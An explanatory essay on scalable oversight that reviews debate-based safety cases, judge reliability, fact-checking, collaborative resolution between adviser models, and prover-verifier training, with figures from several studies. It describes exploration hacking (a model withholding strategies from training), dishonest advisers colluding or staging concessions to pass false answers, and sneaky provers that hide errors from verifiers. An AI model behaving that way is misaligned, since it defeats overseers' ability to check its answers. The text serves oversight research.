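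### What a safety case assumes about the judge

Buhl and colleagues' safety case for an AI research agent in a confined datacentre combines four claims. First, training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing strategy. Second, at such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Third, further training during use keeps the error rate below some limit $\varepsilon$. Fourth, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate below $\varepsilon$.

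The second claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call good human input. People, or models that simulate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually have to judge in debates. To make this more plausible, Buhl and colleagues exclude questions about values and consider only technical ones, where they expect less systematic bias. Irving nevertheless describes systematic human error as a weak point identified in both this safety case and Anthropic's research agenda.

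The example with ten bad questions shows why testing the judge before training can't establish that this assumption holds. The debaters' strategies determine which questions reach the judge, and training changes those strategies. A developer would need to measure the judge's errors again on disputes between the trained debaters, using problems with known answers.

Google DeepMind trained debaters to win, and its experiment offers the best evidence so far that a judge can remain reliable while debaters train against it. The experiment covered only mathematics, with word limits and a judge similar in design to the debaters. The remaining errors would also matter when the stakes are higher. Training on debates left the model 2.6 percentage points less accurate than training on true answers. If the same difference held in use, the model would give about 260 more wrong answers in every 10,000.

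The experiment supports the claim about equilibrium less strongly. The researchers had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. They may have been close to an equilibrium, or they may just have stopped finding better strategies.

Buhl and colleagues worry about a deliberate form of this problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One check they suggest is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and that the sketch can't currently support a strong argument that a system is safe.

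None of the training experiments used the protocol that the safety case relies on, the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The judge in Google DeepMind's debates read Alice's whole solution, but debaters in a recursive debate have much more control over what the judge sees. A judge that is reliable in short debates about whole solutions might therefore fail in the recursive debates that the theory recommends.

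The safety case also relies on debates to check the agent's finished papers. If the critic learned to condemn every paper, as Wells and colleagues' critic did with solutions, training might still produce a more accurate agent, but the checks would block much of its sound research.

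## Which changes to the exchange help a weak judge?

Google DeepMind's judge stayed reliable partly because a word limit stopped the critic from overwhelming it. Designers can also take some work away from the judge by giving it a fact-checker, asking the advisers to settle their dispute before it rules, or training models to write answers that are easier to check. But the verdict then depends on whoever does that work instead.

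### A fact-checker with a few questions

One way to help a judge that can't see the evidence is to let it look some of it up. A small 2026 experiment tested this with debates about three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had descriptions of the continents and debated each of 106 questions about them three times. The judge saw only the debate but could send a few claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the same model that also had the description. The fact-checker answered "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

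| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70-billion judge | Dishonest side wins, 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. With two questions, each judge's error rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than with none, which is probably more than chance would produce. The smaller judge's other increases could be due to chance.

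When fact-checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the two judges tended to go wrong in different ways. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had said "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text said that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the answer should have been "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the fact-checker confirmed the statement, the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument.

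A better fact-checker would fix much of the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because a judge has to understand an argument fairly well to know which of its claims matter. The judge here had to choose which claim to check, whereas in a recursive debate the opponent chooses it.

The debaters were probably poor liars, because the larger judge was right 98% of the time without fact-checking, even though it knew nothing about the continents. Fact-checking might help more against better liars, but they could also learn to include true but irrelevant claims for the judge to check. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because it comes from only 39 debates and the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

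### Advisers who settle their own dispute

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from human mediation. They asked the advisers to work out who was right, instead of asking a weak judge to choose between two opposing arguments.

Two different models separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it picks the side with the stronger argument or calls a tie. It then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The models repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.

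The judge then receives the question, both advisers' latest answers and reasoning, and a note of whether they agree. It is instructed to look for logical gaps and inconsistencies rather than rely on its own knowledge of the subject. It may reject an answer that both advisers accept.

One question asks for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because $(3+3/7)\times 7=24$. GPT-4o answered 6, but the only calculation it could offer was $3\times 7+3$, which leaves out a 7. GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds in the debate, but could admit the mistake in the collaborative version. Both methods led to the right verdict on this question.

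#### Results

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions from three very difficult exam sets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On each question, exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start, so picking between their answers at random would score 50%. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Two separate explanations | Debate | Collaboration | Always following the better adviser |
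|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those. But debate was a weak baseline, because judges averaged 49.2% with it, no better than choosing at random. They did better with two separate explanations and no exchange. With the first pair of advisers, those separate explanations also beat collaboration.

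The researchers then added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the first pair and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can confirm an agreed answer more easily than it can settle a sophisticated dispute, and that a stronger judge can learn from the dispute.

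This pattern comes from one pair of advisers, and the ranking of judges is uncertain. Working alone on GPQA, Gemma answered only two more questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini, yet collaboration raised Gemma's score by 15.9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.6.

#### What the judge contributes

Let $T$ be the share of questions on which the advisers agree on the right answer, $S$ the share on which they still disagree at the end, and $q$ the judge's chance of settling such a disagreement correctly. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

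$$T+qS.$$

In a debate, the advisers never agree, so accuracy is $q$. In the collaborative version, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 still disagreed on only 10 of 252 questions. Replacing a judge who flips a coin with a perfect one would therefore raise accuracy by only about two percentage points, unless the better judge also rejected some answers the advisers agreed on.

GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers that the advisers agreed on, and its accuracy implies that more than a third of those were wrong. It did little more than pass on the advisers' agreement, though Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as verifying it. This reliance on the advisers explains why collaboration suits weak judges. On GPQA, the two judges were 22 points apart when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 debated, but three points apart when the models collaborated.

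Agreement can also make a good adviser worse. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 63.6% of the disputed questions correctly before it talked to GPT-4o. After the two models worked together, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were right only 38.6% of the time.

The advisers' confidence gave little warning of such mistakes. The researchers counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and calculated each adviser's Brier score, where lower is better. An adviser who always said "high" would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, so it was nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

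The paper also proves that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated. The theorem guarantees an accuracy of about $1-8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the worse adviser's Brier score. With the experiment's confidence scale, $\beta$ is at least 0.0625, so the theorem guarantees at most 50% accuracy and the case for collaboration depends on the experimental results.

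### When both advisers are wrong

A method that relies on agreement does not protect against an error that both advisers share. The experiment couldn't measure this risk because it excluded every question on which both advisers started with a wrong answer.

Suppose two advisers answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600, only one is right on 300, and both give the same wrong answer on 100. If collaboration settles 62% of the disputes correctly, the final answers are right on 786 questions. Settling every dispute correctly would raise this to 900, but the other 100 answers would stay wrong because the advisers agree on them. Using different models should reduce the number of shared errors, although models from different developers in the nine-model panel still made many of the same mistakes.

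Collusion would be worse, because a false answer could appear to have survived criticism. Two dishonest advisers could both begin with the same false answer, or stage a disagreement and have one of them concede. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers mostly follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate is about as vulnerable as their own collaborative method if a model is fundamentally dishonest. That seems too generous to collaboration, because collaborating advisers lack the incentive that opposed rewards give debaters to expose each other's lies.

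They came closest to testing manipulation when they told one adviser to flatter the other and win its agreement. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 68%. This is mildly reassuring, but that adviser was defending an answer it had reached itself, not one it knew to be false. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), on how discussions between models fail, also warns that group dynamics like those among people can bias the result.

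### Looking for errors together

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to finding errors in GPT-4's work. Two models each say whether a response contains an error, and if they agree, their answer is the verdict. If they disagree, they exchange arguments, but are told to supply what the other has missed, accept its valid points, quote the task's requirements and name a possible weakness in their own case. A judge then decides. In the main experiments, the judge was the same model as the first debater.

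The researchers scored the verdicts with F2, a relative of the F1 score that penalises a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm. If $C$ is the number of errors caught, $M$ the number missed and $A$ the number of false alarms, it is

$$\frac{5C}{5C+4M+A}.$$

In ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the collaborative version averaged 83.5 out of 100 across three tasks, compared with 62.1 for competitive debate and 81.0 for the better model alone. The gain is hard to interpret because about 62% of the responses contained an error, and a judge who flagged every response without reading it would have scored about 89.

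One task was to check maths problems written by GPT-4, of which 87 were faulty and 53 sound. The table shows how many verdicts of each kind there were, which can be calculated from the published scores, for a single run in which Llama debated DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and also acted as the judge.

| Method | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms, of 53 | F2 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
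| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 50% |
| Llama alone | 86 | 44 | 90.0 | 58% |
| Competitive debate | 37 | 16 | 46.1 | 56% |
| Collaborative debate | 84 | 34 | 90.1 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 | 78% |

Collaboration helped Llama tell faulty problems from sound ones, but Llama would have done much better by always accepting DeepSeek-R1's answer. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama as the debaters, collaboration caught all 87 errors but also flagged 48 of the 53 sound problems, so its balanced accuracy was only 55%, compared with 56% for competitive debate. The large difference in F2 between the two methods came mostly from how often the judge flagged problems as faulty.

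Chen and colleagues also argue from game theory that collaboration should do at least as well as competition. But they compare the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best equilibrium of the collaborative one, and they assume that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge. A developer who could rely on debaters wanting this would have much less need for oversight.

Shared errors were common in their own data. Even a judge that sided with the right model in every disagreement would have removed only 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task, because both models made the rest. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and a weaker model as judge, collaboration scored 74 on F2, compared with 82 for one copy alone.

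### Training answers to be checkable

Another approach is to make the answer itself easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a large model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

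They then trained two models in alternating rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned from known answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. Its reward favoured right solutions that convinced the verifier when it was in the helpful role, and wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it was in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained partly on solutions from both roles.

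Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the original model and just as easy to check, but less accurate than the model trained only to give right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training can therefore make honest answers easier to check while producing a model that is better at hiding its errors. It helps a weak judge only when the model answers in its helpful role.

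The verifier's size mattered too. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose work was hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings may explain the failures at both extremes, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything.

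Their method needs problems with known answers, and they didn't test whether the clearer style carries over to subjects that lack such problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still listed prover-verifier games as one of three main families of oversight methods, alongside critique and debate, and proposed testing all three on solutions in which experts had marked the errors.

### Less competence, or competence elsewhere?

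A change to the debate lowers the competence required of the judge if a weaker judge can do the remaining task and nobody has to trust the debaters more than before. Verified quotations meet this standard because software can check that a quotation appears in the source without understanding it. A single critique partly meets it because the judge has to check an objection but not think of one. Prover-verifier training lowers the skill needed to follow an honest solution, at least in grade-school maths, but it requires problems with known answers.

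Other changes mostly move the need for competence to a different step or participant. With a fact-checker, the judge doesn't have to look up a claim, but it must still choose the right claim to check and understand the reply. A word limit shifts work from the judge to the critic.

Collaboration between the advisers has the largest effect, and it makes the judge's ability nearly irrelevant. A principal using it should therefore test the advisers rather than the judge, especially on questions where both advisers start out wrong. The principal could also ask another model to argue against every answer the advisers agree on. That model would have a reason to object, as an opponent in a debate does, but the judge would again have to decide whether its objections were sound.
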